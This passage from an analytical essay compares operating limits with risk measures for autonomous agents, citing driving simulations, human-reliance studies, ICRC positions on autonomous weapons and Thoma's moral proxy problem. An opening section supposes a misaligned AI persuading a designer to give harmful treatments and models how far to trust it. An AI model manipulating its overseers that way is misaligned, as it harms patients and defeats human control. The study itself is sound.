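In the model, the case for limiting the AI is weaker where chance is greatest. As $w$ rises, the designer reduces reliance on the AI one subgroup at a time, leaving those closest to 50-50 until last. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65% of patients in one subgroup and 52% in another need treatment. Their formulas imply that the designer cuts the AI's influence in the 65% subgroup once $w$ passes 0.125, but waits until about 0.48 in the 52% subgroup. The safe level of influence is only 4% of patients in the 52% subgroup, compared with 30% in the 65% subgroup, so cutting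 to that level would give up almost all of the AI's potential help. But subgroups in which fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment keep full trust until $w$ reaches 1/2, when the designer stops relying on the AI in every subgroup.

This order assumes that the uncertainty is reducible, which is false at the blocked corner. In the model's best case, the AI's attribute reveals exactly who needs treatment, but a truck with the same view as everyone else can't tell which corners hide a car. If no attribute helped to predict who needed treatment in the 40% subgroup, an aligned AI could at best advise against treating anyone in it, and the designer wouldn't have treated them anyway. A misaligned AI could still persuade the designer to treat patients at an average loss of 0.2 each. So when the uncertainty is entirely due to chance, asking the AI for predictions brings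 a risk and no benefit. The truck might still be worth using for other reasons, such as faster braking.

### Do explanations and warnings help people overrule an agent?

A limit would be less necessary if a supervisor could tell when the agent was wrong. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure it, uses a definition that requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance.

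Explanations seem to increase reliance more than they improve judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four versions of an AI adviser that was right in 75% of trials. People who saw only the adviser's overall recommendation relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of trials. The figure was 63.1% for those who also saw separate advice for each type of input, 63.9% for those who saw explanations instead, and 66.9% for those who saw both. People did better because they followed the adviser more often, but they became no better at telling its good advice from bad. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

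Warnings may not help people judge when to rely on a model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomised online experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with help from a language model. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but in general none improved appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

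Reviews of earlier work differ on whether showing uncertainty helps. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), it can calibrate trust and reduce over-reliance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Both can be true, because people who trust everything less will accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

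*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found somewhat more encouraging results in teams of people answering questions with AI help. The teams missed only 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, and the AI misled them in only 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer. But when judging explanations, they put weight on surface signals such as quotations, while the best predictors of a correct answer were how well the AI had understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was.

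People in all of these experiments were judging advice, and they would have less time if they were supervising a moving vehicle. The results favour limits that designers set in advance over a plan that relies on a supervisor to spot each bad decision. They also count against fallbacks in which a person has to decide whether the agent is right. Finally, they suggest that trust should come from a record of performance. This fits with another finding in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, that feedback about an AI's past performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate.

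### Ruling out unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a version of this argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In May 2021 it said that "unpredictable autonomous weapon systems should be expressly ruled out", meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and situations of use.

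The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal reasoning. The laws of war require commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful. Commanders who activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, or when, so they must judge every possible strike in advance. They can do this only if tight restrictions keep the number of possible strikes small. If the user can't understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing".

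The ICRC also considers swarms, large groups of cooperating weapons that may behave in ways nobody designed, so their users could predict them only through probability distributions. It finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate a swarm's effects on that basis, and concludes that such swarms would probably be unlawful if they rely on machine learning. An agent that optimises CVaR needs only a known distribution, but the ICRC objects that a commander has to answer for each strike, and a good average over the worst 5% of strikes does not make any one of them lawful.

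Landmines show that unpredictable effects can justify banning a weapon even when people understand how it works. The ICRC classes landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A person who lays a mine does not know who will step on it. Many states first restricted anti-personnel mines and later banned them because of their indiscriminate effects, which a complete explanation of the mechanism would not have changed.

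Governments have not agreed to a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under rules that require consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. An expert group will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. By a campaign group's count, 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks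 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The talks expose a gap in the fourth premise. People who don't understand an autonomous weapon can set a limit on where it may operate, and can often check whether it stays within that limit, but they can't enforce the limit if the states that build the weapon refuse to be bound by it. A road authority that licenses trucks has more power over their owners than these people have over those states.

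### Should ignorance trigger the limit instead?

A risk measure seems like it should work best at the blocked corner, where an experienced truck has learned the odds. Among unfamiliar fast cars, its estimates are much less reliable. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents should be cautious mainly about their own ignorance, because most of the uncertainty in reinforcement learning comes from lack of information.

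They compare two objectives. The agent considers several possible worlds $\mu$ and gives each a probability $\xi(\mu)$. It also has a utility function $U$ that makes it averse to low returns. It can maximise either

$$\sum_\mu \xi(\mu)\,E_\mu[U(R)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_\mu \xi(\mu)\,U\big(E_\mu[R]\big).$$

The left-hand objective applies the utility function to every possible return. The right-hand objective first averages the returns within each world, which removes the effect of chance, and then applies the utility function to those averages. Only the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in can then make it cautious.

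Suppose "go" has a known crash rate of 10% at the blocked corner. In fast traffic, the truck assigns a 90% probability to "go" always being safe and a 10% probability to it always ending in a crash. As before, a clean crossing returns 10 and a crash −10. The table uses the paper's utility function, $U(x) = e^{\beta x}/\beta$, with $\beta = -0.1$, and converts each result into the guaranteed return with the same utility.

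| Objective | "Go" at the blocked corner | "Go" in fast traffic | "Slow" in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each return | 5.1 | 5.1 | 7 |
| Utility of each world's average | 8 | 5.1 | 7 |

The truck slows down in both places with the left-hand objective, but only in the unfamiliar traffic with the right-hand one. The example shows that the left-hand objective penalises ignorance as much as chance, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive only to chance. The two objectives differ because the right-hand one ignores chance.

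They tested their approach on small problems. In one, an agent moves along a chain of states towards a large reward and may fall back to the start. Every method learned the same behaviour when the chain stayed the same. But when the chain changed with each attempt and the agent didn't know which one it was in, only the method that was cautious about ignorance found a good risk-averse policy. These toy problems include no other road users, so the results show that the method does what its designers intended but not that it would make a truck safe.

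An epistemic trigger has two other advantages. The limit it places on the agent can be temporary, and it applies where the agent's probability estimates are least reliable, which is where people have most reason to worry that they cannot inspect those estimates.

But an agent that accounts only for its own ignorance would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash at every blocked corner if the average return was high enough. It also needs a risk measure or a cap on the probability of harm to deal with chance. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis support their emphasis on ignorance by calling driving nearly deterministic. That is reasonable for brakes and steering, but not for a car behind a parked van. In a later thesis, *Risk-Averse Decision-Making under Parametric Uncertainty* (2022), Eriksson says more cautiously that chance may not matter so much in driving if the agent knows how the world works. The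 thesis also describes a composite risk measure that weighs both ignorance and chance.

An epistemic trigger is opaque too, because the truck's estimate of how reliable its odds are is another output of its networks. In tests by Wizgall and colleagues, estimates of ignorance were the less accurate of the two kinds of uncertainty estimate, so outsiders still need a record of past predictions to check the truck's odds against.

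### What a person adds, and how an agent earns a record

A person who takes over at the corner with the same view as the truck can't see the hidden car either, so the outcome is just as much a matter of chance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that supports this point. Showing people an AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, partly because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

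A person makes the crossing safer only if they have something the truck lacks, such as a better view or the sense to wait. The usual reply is that the person is there to take responsibility, as the ICRC requires of commanders, which may matter in law but doesn't lower the chance of a crash. Where the person has no advantage over the truck, the better fallback is for the truck to stop or creep forward, neither of which requires anyone to predict chance events.

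Keeping the truck out also prevents it from showing that it can cross at blocked corners, so it would never meet the condition for lifting the limit. This objection is strongest when the agent's own action needs testing, such as how well it merges into fast traffic.

The argument is weaker at the blocked corner. A truck that stops at the line can record what it would have done and the odds it would have relied on, then creep forward and see whether a car was there. After 3,000 such stops with a car present at 300 of them, the engineers would know the frequency to within about one percentage point and whether the truck's predictions had been accurate, without anyone having taken the gamble. This method misses effects that depend on the truck going, such as the hidden driver braking for it. The company can study some of those in simulation or on a closed track, and then allow real crossings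 at low speed under supervision. It should say beforehand what record would be enough to relax the limit. Otherwise it could keep raising the standard or quietly lower it.

Even a long and accurate record doesn't always justify lifting the limit. Suppose the 3,000 stops confirm that a car is present one time in ten, as the truck predicted. The engineers now have good reason to trust its odds, but by those odds one in ten full-speed crossings would risk a crash, so they should keep the limit until someone improves the truck's view.

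## Simulation experiments that compare or combine the two

Keeping a truck out of a blocked corner makes every trip take longer. A simulator can measure this delay and how many crashes a limit prevents compared with a risk measure. Hoel and colleagues did this for their truck, using the same simulator and test runs for both approaches.

### A risk measure against a threshold

The simulated truck is 12 metres long and starts 200 metres from the junction. A new car appears about every ten seconds in the sparse-traffic version and about every two seconds in the dense version, where the objects that block the view also stand further from the junction. Each agent trained for 3 million steps and then drove 1,000 test runs. The team trained every agent five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. A run ended when the truck crossed, crashed or reached the 100-second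 limit.

Each CVaR agent used its α from the start of training. The threshold agents used the risk-neutral network, but the truck braked for the stop line whenever the standard deviation of the predicted return reached a limit σ. If it was too late to stop before the junction, the truck took the network's recommended action, because stopping in the middle of a junction also causes crashes.

| Traffic | Agent | Setting | Collisions | Average crossing time |
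|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Risk-neutral | α = 1, no threshold | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Dense | CVaR | α = 0.75 | 1.0% | 34.2 s |
| Dense | CVaR | α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Dense | CVaR | α = 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s |
| Dense | CVaR | α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Dense | Threshold | σ = 4.0 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| Dense | Threshold | σ = 3.0 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| Dense | Threshold | σ = 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
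| Dense | Threshold | σ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Sparse | Risk-neutral | α = 1 | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| Sparse | CVaR | α = 0.5 | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

In dense traffic, the uncertainty threshold (σ = 2.0) and CVaR (α = 0.1) both had a collision rate of 0.2%, but crossings with the threshold were 5.8 seconds faster on average. Average times varied by only about a second between training runs. Over 1,000 crossings, both methods prevent 15 of the risk-neutral agent's 17 crashes, but the threshold adds about 7 minutes of crossing time per crash prevented, compared with about 13 minutes for CVaR.

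Tightening the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 removes the last two crashes but takes roughly three hours of truck time for each crash avoided. That may still be worthwhile, since a serious crash is far worse than losing three hours of a truck's time. But zero crashes in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%, and all five trained versions were tested on the same 1,000 runs.

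Caution caused much less delay per crash prevented in sparse traffic. The risk-neutral truck drove through at full speed whenever it saw no car, and about one run in ten ended in a crash. With α = 0.5, the truck slowed down enough to stop if a car appeared, which added about 77 seconds of delay for each crash it prevented. In one run with a hidden car coming from the west, both networks predicted a small chance of a negative return, so the agents behaved differently because they gave that chance different weight.

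The team did not test the threshold in sparse traffic, which is most like our blocked corner. The threshold's advantage was therefore shown only in dense traffic, where the truck also has to predict what visible cars will do. In one test run, a car had slowed down behind another that was turning off. The network predicted that the slowing car would probably turn too, so "go" had the best average, with a variance of 12. A threshold of σ = 3.0 (a variance of 9) stops the truck and prevents a crash, while σ = 4.0 (a variance of 16) lets the truck go.

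Hoel and colleagues conclude that the two approaches achieve similar results. They see convenience as the threshold's main advantage when a backup policy exists, because designers can adjust σ without retraining.

This convenience has a drawback similar to the problem with lowering α after training. The network's variance is estimated for a truck that drives without a threshold, so a truck far from the corner may brake because of a later risk that the threshold would have kept it from taking. This did no obvious harm in the test, but it could make a truck stop too early in other settings.

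The team also tested its combined agent, which has ten networks. With only a chance threshold of 1.5, the agent crashed in 0.3% of runs and took 47.2 seconds. Adding an ignorance threshold of 1.0 reduced collisions to 0.0% and increased the time to 48.9 seconds. With the chance threshold alone, the agent needed 71.1 seconds to reach 0.0%. Checking for ignorance was therefore worthwhile even in familiar traffic, perhaps because the situations that cause crashes are rare in training. When other cars drove faster than in training, the agent without an ignorance threshold crashed more often as their speed increased. A strict ignorance threshold prevented this increase in crashes, but more runs ended with the truck still waiting.

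### What the truck test cannot show

The simulator's crossing cars would normally brake even for a truck that failed to give way, but the team switched this braking off to make the differences between agents clearer. The collision rates are therefore useful for comparing agents but of little use for estimating how often a real truck would crash.

More importantly for the choice between the two approaches, stopping carried almost no risk, because cars entered only from the sides and nothing could hit the truck from behind. If stopping had been dangerous in some places, a CVaR agent could have learned this from its returns and stopped there less often, while the threshold agent would have kept stopping. Adding traffic behind the truck could therefore reverse the ranking in the table.

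The truck also had perfect information about every car in view, and the team has not yet tested the agents with noisy sensors. All the results come from one simulator and two junction layouts. We can identify σ = 2.0 as a good setting only from the test results, whereas a company would have to choose σ before its trucks drove. It could not simply reuse 2.0, because the right value depends on the size of the rewards.

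### A hazard with too little data

CVaR agents can fail where a threshold on ignorance would help, and Löhr and colleagues built a small driving task around this weakness. A car has to reach a target on a grid. The short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance in each cell. A longer route is safe but has a lower average reward. The agent can't experiment, so it plans from a fixed dataset with plenty of observations of the ordinary cells but only *k* of each hazardous one.

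The experiment compared three agents. One maximised the average reward and always took the short route. The CVaR agent mentioned earlier took the short route as long as the data contained no crash, which has about a 21% chance of happening with five observations of each cell. A credal agent, which planned for the worst plausible crash rates, took the detour at every value of *k* and never crashed.

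After five observations of a cell without a crash, a crash rate as high as 45% is still plausible at the 0.05 cut-off we used for the third gamble. So the credal agent avoids the cell for lack of data, much as it would under an operating limit on ignorance. As data accumulate, the plausible range narrows around the true rate, and the agent then avoids the cell because the known risk is too high.

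However, the short route was dangerous in every version of the task, so an agent that always took the detour, regardless of the data, would have had the same perfect record. To measure the downside of this caution, the researchers would need to include short routes that look equally unfamiliar but are safe, and count how often the agent refuses them.

### A filter that tightens with uncertainty

Another way to combine the approaches is to choose the action with a risk measure and check it with a separate program called a *safety filter*. The filter replaces an action that breaks a safety rule with the closest action that satisfies the rule. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number that stays positive while the vehicle is far enough from an obstacle. The closer the number is to zero, the more slowly the filter lets it fall, so the vehicle has to brake before it gets too close.

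*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a filter with a policy that maximises CVaR at α = 0.25. Five networks estimate the returns, and a single uncertainty score combines the spread within the worst quarter of each network's estimates with the spread between networks over that quarter. The filter becomes stricter as the score rises, and tightens twice as fast above the 97.5th percentile.

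The experiment uses a simulated four-lane junction without traffic lights. The table gives results for trips to random destinations and for left turns across denser traffic. A run counts as frozen if the car stops making progress, and as a violation if it ends in a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

| Controller | Random: success | Random: frozen | Random: violation | Left turn: success | Left turn: frozen | Left turn: violation |
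|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy without a filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| CVaR policy with the adjustable filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% |

The adjustable filter roughly halved the CVaR policy's violations but made the car freeze a little more often. With the fixed filter, the car committed few violations, mainly because it hardly moved. When the researchers made the risk measure too cautious by lowering α towards 0.1, the car also began to freeze because it treated ordinary situations as dangerous.

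Recovery RL is an earlier method that works like an operating limit. When the predicted risk of a violation exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over. It did badly here, freezing often and committing no fewer violations than the unfiltered CVaR policy on left turns. This may not contradict the truck experiment, where a threshold did well, because Li and colleagues report only one threshold for Recovery RL, and another might have produced a much better balance. The car also had to learn its recovery policy, whereas the truck could simply stop at the line.

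The adjustable filter has a weakness that may not show up in these averages. It is looser than the standard rule whenever uncertainty is below the 95th percentile, which covers about 19 in 20 decisions. If all five networks confidently make the same mistake, uncertainty will be low and the filter will loosen when the car most needs protection. The researchers tested the car in one scene unlike its training, with three crashed vehicles blocking the junction. The uncertainty score rose sharply and the car crept around them, but one success is little evidence of how often the score would miss such a danger.

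### Switching once a risk budget is spent

Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, reversed the roles by making the risk measure the fallback. Their car normally uses a lenient filter that treats the measured positions of pedestrians as exact. A limit on recent risky steps determines when the car switches to a strict filter, which samples 100 combinations of possible car and pedestrian positions and constrains the CVaR of the worst 5%.

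The car's safety margin $h$ changes from step to step according to

$$h_{k+1} \ge \mu h_k + c\,r_k,$$

where $\mu$ is slightly below 1, $c$ is a positive constant and $r_k$ measures how safe the action at step $k$ is. A good step has $r_k$ of at least $\delta$. A bad step falls below that, but never below $-\bar\nu$. Suppose the designers allow one bad step in any five. The worst case is that it comes last, when no good step can make up for it. If the margin was not negative at the start, it is still not negative after the five steps as long as

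$$\delta(\mu + \mu^2 + \mu^3 + \mu^4) \ge \bar\nu.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the researchers' settings allow a $\bar\nu$ of 3.8, so four good steps offset one bad step that is nearly four times as large as each good one.

The experiments tested two triggers. The quality trigger switches to the strict filter as soon as the budget is used up. The feasibility trigger also waits until the lenient filter fails to find an acceptable action. The hardest test had three pedestrians, whose measured positions could be off by up to 5 metres in each direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 metres from everyone.

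| Filter | Success over 300 runs | Average closest distance | Average deviation from path | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22.4 ms |
| Strict only | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56.2 ms |
| Feasibility trigger | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24.2 ms |
| Quality trigger | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 25.7 ms |

Across the pedestrian scenarios, the strict filter ran in less than 3% of steps, yet switching to it removed most of the lenient filter's failures. The difference between 98% and 96% could be chance, with 300 runs each. The feasibility trigger's drop to 94% is probably real, since it waits until no acceptable action is left and so reacts late.

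The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. It assumes that an acceptable action always exists, but even in successful runs the program reported finding none in about 16% of steps. A car that comes too close to a pedestrian in 4% of such encounters is also far from ready for a street. The experiment does support using a computationally demanding risk calculation only when a less demanding check shows that the margin is shrinking.

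### The best level of caution changes

Switching filters gives a car two levels of caution, whereas Liu, Van Kampen and De Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, let α vary continuously between 0.1 and 1. They trained a 27.5-gram drone with four laser sensors to fly around obstacles it could only partly detect. When the spread in the worse half of the drone's predicted returns grows, α falls and the drone flies more cautiously, and α rises again as the spread shrinks.

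With only two obstacles, the level of caution made little difference. With twelve, it mattered a great deal. These are the results over 100 simulated courses:

| Setting | Reached the goal | Collided | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive α | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

At α = 0.1, the drone avoided most collisions but often ran out of time. The adaptive drone was about as safe and much faster, because it slowed down only among the obstacles. The team then flew a real drone through three indoor courses, with 15 flights for each of three settings. The risk-neutral drone crashed five times, and the other two never crashed. The adaptive drone was 14% to 20% faster on average than the one with α = 0.1, depending on the course. All three got stuck inside a U-shaped obstacle, probably because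 they had seldom met that shape in training, and adjusting α did not help.

The agent can also learn how cautious to be. In *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot crosses a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles. Its policy sets a risk level and an extra safety margin for each nearby obstacle, and a CVaR filter enforces them. The robot reached its goal in 97.0% of runs, compared with 92.0% when the risk levels were fixed.

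The detailed results suggest that adapting the risk level does little by itself. When the safety margin was fixed, learning the risk levels raised the success rate only from 84.8% to 85.4%. An earlier controller that adapted its risk level by a hand-written rule succeeded in 52.0% of runs, slightly fewer than a similar controller with a fixed level. The simulator gave the robot the exact probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to estimate.

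The two approaches overlap in both experiments. The drone adjusts its risk measure using an estimate of uncertainty that would trigger an operating limit in another design. This lets the drone respond to uncertainty without an abrupt switch, but no level of uncertainty requires it to stop.

### Avoiding chance but seeking out ignorance

All the limits on ignorance so far keep an agent away from what it doesn't know. During training, this can stop the agent from gathering the data it lacks. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) built a planner that subtracts a penalty for chance from the value of each plan and adds a bonus for ignorance. It separately penalises plans that are too likely to break a safety rule, whether the risk comes from chance or ignorance.

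In the main test, an agent has to cross a pool of lava by one of three bridges. The shortest is exposed to random gusts of wind, another is longer but calm, and the longest has protective walls. Without the bonus, the agent found one way across and stopped exploring. With it, the agent explored much more of the maze, including the windy bridge, until its model could predict how dangerous the wind was. An agent with a bonus for all uncertainty might have kept returning to the windy bridge, because more data would not make the gusts predictable.

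In the next experiment, planners with and without the penalty for chance used the same well-trained model. Over 50 runs, success rose from 58% without the penalty to as much as 96% with it. A very large penalty made the agent move extremely slowly. In another test, a robot arm had to move a box through an area where its grip was unreliable. With the penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only after leaving that area.

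For the truck, this supports exploring unfamiliar traffic in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, and avoiding such traffic on the road until training is complete. The bonus would be dangerous on a real road because it would reward the truck for driving into unfamiliar situations.

### Agreement on caution, no evidence on trust

The experiments consistently show that agents which optimise only average return crash too often, and that moderate caution prevents most of those crashes with a modest loss of performance. They also show that too much caution, whether from a small α, a low threshold or a strict filter, leaves agents waiting or frozen. The combined designs generally did best, but their designers ran the tests and chose the settings for the competing methods. Only the truck experiment varied both α and an uncertainty threshold over a range, as a fair comparison requires.

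None of these experiments tested explainability or trust. They measured collisions, delays and frozen runs, and no person had to predict, supervise or approve what an agent did. They therefore neither support nor refute the argument that people can understand and check an operating limit more easily than a risk measure. The combined designs may be harder to check, because their level of caution changes from moment to moment.

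Researchers could test whether an uncertainty limit makes an agent easier to understand by using the trucks that Hoel and colleagues have already trained. The risk-measure agent with α = 0.1 and the threshold agent with σ = 2.0 crash equally often in dense traffic. One group of people could watch recordings of the risk-measure agent and another group recordings of the threshold agent, and each group could then predict whether its truck would go or stop at new junctions. If people predicted the threshold agent better, that would be the first evidence from these experiments that the limit helps people understand an agent.

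## Whether risk is judged per decision or across a fleet

In these experiments, each agent's objective depended only on its own return. A company that sold 10,000 of the trucks would choose a level of caution for all of them at once, and a gamble that looks reckless for one truck can look safe across 10,000. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of decision theory, argues that the right level of caution depends on whose decision the truck is making.

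### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, assumes that agents such as self-driving cars can't bear moral responsibility themselves. They act as *moral proxies*, deciding on behalf of people. A self-driving truck could stand in for what Thoma calls a low-level agent, such as its owner or the driver it replaced, or for a high-level agent, such as the designer or regulator who controls every copy. The moral proxy problem is to decide which. Thoma argues in five steps that the answer affects how cautious the machine should be.

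1. Designers normally build agents to be risk-neutral about whatever their objective measures.
2. People are often not risk-neutral, even about lives. Suppose a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise save nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a dispatcher who preferred the certain rescue would be neither irrational nor immoral.
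3. A machine that stands in for this dispatcher should therefore be free to be equally cautious. Users could choose its risk setting, for example.
4. The machine's designer settles many such cases at once. In 100 independent cases, always gambling saves 150 people on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Insisting on the certain rescues now looks unreasonable.
5. A machine that stands in for the designer should therefore be risk-neutral in each case.

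Thoma finds the same reversal in a driving example. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. She expects many drivers to stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent encounters, however, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths.

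*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. The average gain is $125 a toss (the paper gives $250, which is the combined gain from one win and one loss), and the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is about 7%.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a seminar abstract from the Global Priorities Institute, Thoma calls such attitudes to small and large gambles inconsistent under expected utility theory, which holds that people should maximise the average of a utility function. She adds that the theory doesn't identify which attitude should change, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to copy people's caution about one gamble or their boldness about a hundred.

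The charge of inconsistency, which goes back to a 1963 claim by the economist Paul Samuelson, does not apply to every expected-utility maximiser. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that later work found some who reject one gamble but accept enough of them together. Thoma's dilemma still stands because, as she points out in her chapter, nobody need be inconsistent when the dispatcher faces one case and the designer faces a hundred.

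Thoma considers both of a regulator's options undesirable. Letting machines copy individual caution almost certainly makes the total outcome worse, while requiring risk-neutrality imposes choices that users could reasonably refuse, in areas where the state and technology companies previously had little control. Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't help, because they would first have to agree whether they were deciding about one case or all of them. Thoma thinks the right answer may vary with the context.

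### From one crossing to 10,000

The truck's choice at the blocked corner reverses in the same way. For a single crossing, CVaR at α = 0.5 ranks "slow" above "go", 7 to 6. "Go" has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, so the average return over $n$ independent crossings has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of $6/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.06 for 10,000 crossings. The worst half of possible fleet averages then has a mean of about 7.95, so CVaR at the same α ranks "go" above "slow". The two rankings are consistent because CVaR is applied to a different distribution in each case.

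The reversal can happen with a single truck. The exact value of "go" is 6.97 for 20 crossings and just above 7 for 21, and one truck might meet 21 blocked corners in a week. An owner who considers a week's driving as a whole would therefore agree with the regulator. Thoma accepts that frequent decisions can justify risk-neutrality even for an individual, and limits her dilemma to choices that are rare and serious for the individual. Her earlier article *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma, 2019) argues that under common assumptions about planning, a leading theory that permits extra caution gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory.

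Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, extends the argument to decisions that never repeat exactly. A disease-control officer may face a particular outbreak only once, but that decision belongs to a long series of risky ones. Zhao argues that, over such a series, almost everyone would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher average outcome, and that we should make each choice as the best policy prescribes. The argument applies only if the series is long, the gambles are independent and no single decision has far higher stakes than the rest. Zhao also excludes people who are "extraordinarily risk-averse", whose dislike of losses grows exponentially.

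That exclusion covers entropic risk, a common risk measure that weights losses exponentially. Its score for a total of independent returns is the sum of their separate scores. At λ = 0.05, "go" scores about 6.83 for one crossing and "slow" scores 7; for the total of 10,000 crossings, the scores are about 68,300 and 70,000. A designer who applied this measure to the fleet's total would slow every truck down, however many there were. So judging risk across the fleet instead of per decision matters for CVaR but not for every cautious measure.

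### When the copies fail together

Averaging works because one truck's bad luck is offset by another's good luck. Copies of the same software can fail together, and a storm can hit them all at once. If every pair of crossings has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the fleet's average return is

$$\frac{36}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.01$ between crossings, the average outcome of 10,000 crossings varies as much as the average of 99 independent ones. Adding more trucks never brings the standard deviation of that average below $6\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.6.

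Rare shared failures do more damage than this figure suggests. The table varies only how crashes cluster across the 10,000 crossings. Every crossing has a 10% chance of a crash, "go" has a mean score of 8, and "slow" always scores 7.

| Cause of crashes | Standard deviation of fleet average | CVaR of "go", α = 0.5 | CVaR of "go", α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.06 | 7.95 | 7.84 |
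| 0.1% chance that a fault crashes every truck; otherwise independent | 0.57 | 7.93 | 6.07 |
| 6% chance of such a fault; otherwise independent | 4.5 | 6.82 | −10 |
| One event decides every crossing | 6 | 6 | −10 |

In the last row, 10,000 crossings are no safer than one. Zhao makes the same point using 100 bets settled by a single coin toss, a package that nobody who refused one bet would accept. The 0.1% fault is the more realistic worry. It barely changes the score at α = 0.5, but a regulator who looks at the worst 1% of outcomes would switch to "slow".

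An individual truck can't detect any of this, because its own gamble is identical in all four rows. Making each truck more cautious may reduce the number of dangerous crossings, but measuring the danger of a shared fault requires applying the risk measure to the fleet's total.

The copies can also share a mistaken belief. If hidden cars are present at 20% of corners instead of the estimated 10%, "go" averages 6, and over 10,000 independent crossings the fleet is practically certain to do worse than it would with "slow". Zhao declines to extend his argument to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because the answer is the same on every occasion and errors can't cancel out. The same reasoning applies to a fleet that relies on one model of traffic. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that automated systems are often correlated, and cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed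 trading. They also expect a few companies and models to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

### Who bears the collisions

Even if crashes are independent and the odds are correct, "go" causes about 1,000 collisions in 10,000 crossings. Compared with "slow", it gains 3 on each of the 9,000 crossings without a crash and loses 17 on each of the 1,000 with one, a net gain of 10,000. The truck's owner and customers benefit from the saved time, while many of the crashes injure people in the hidden cars.

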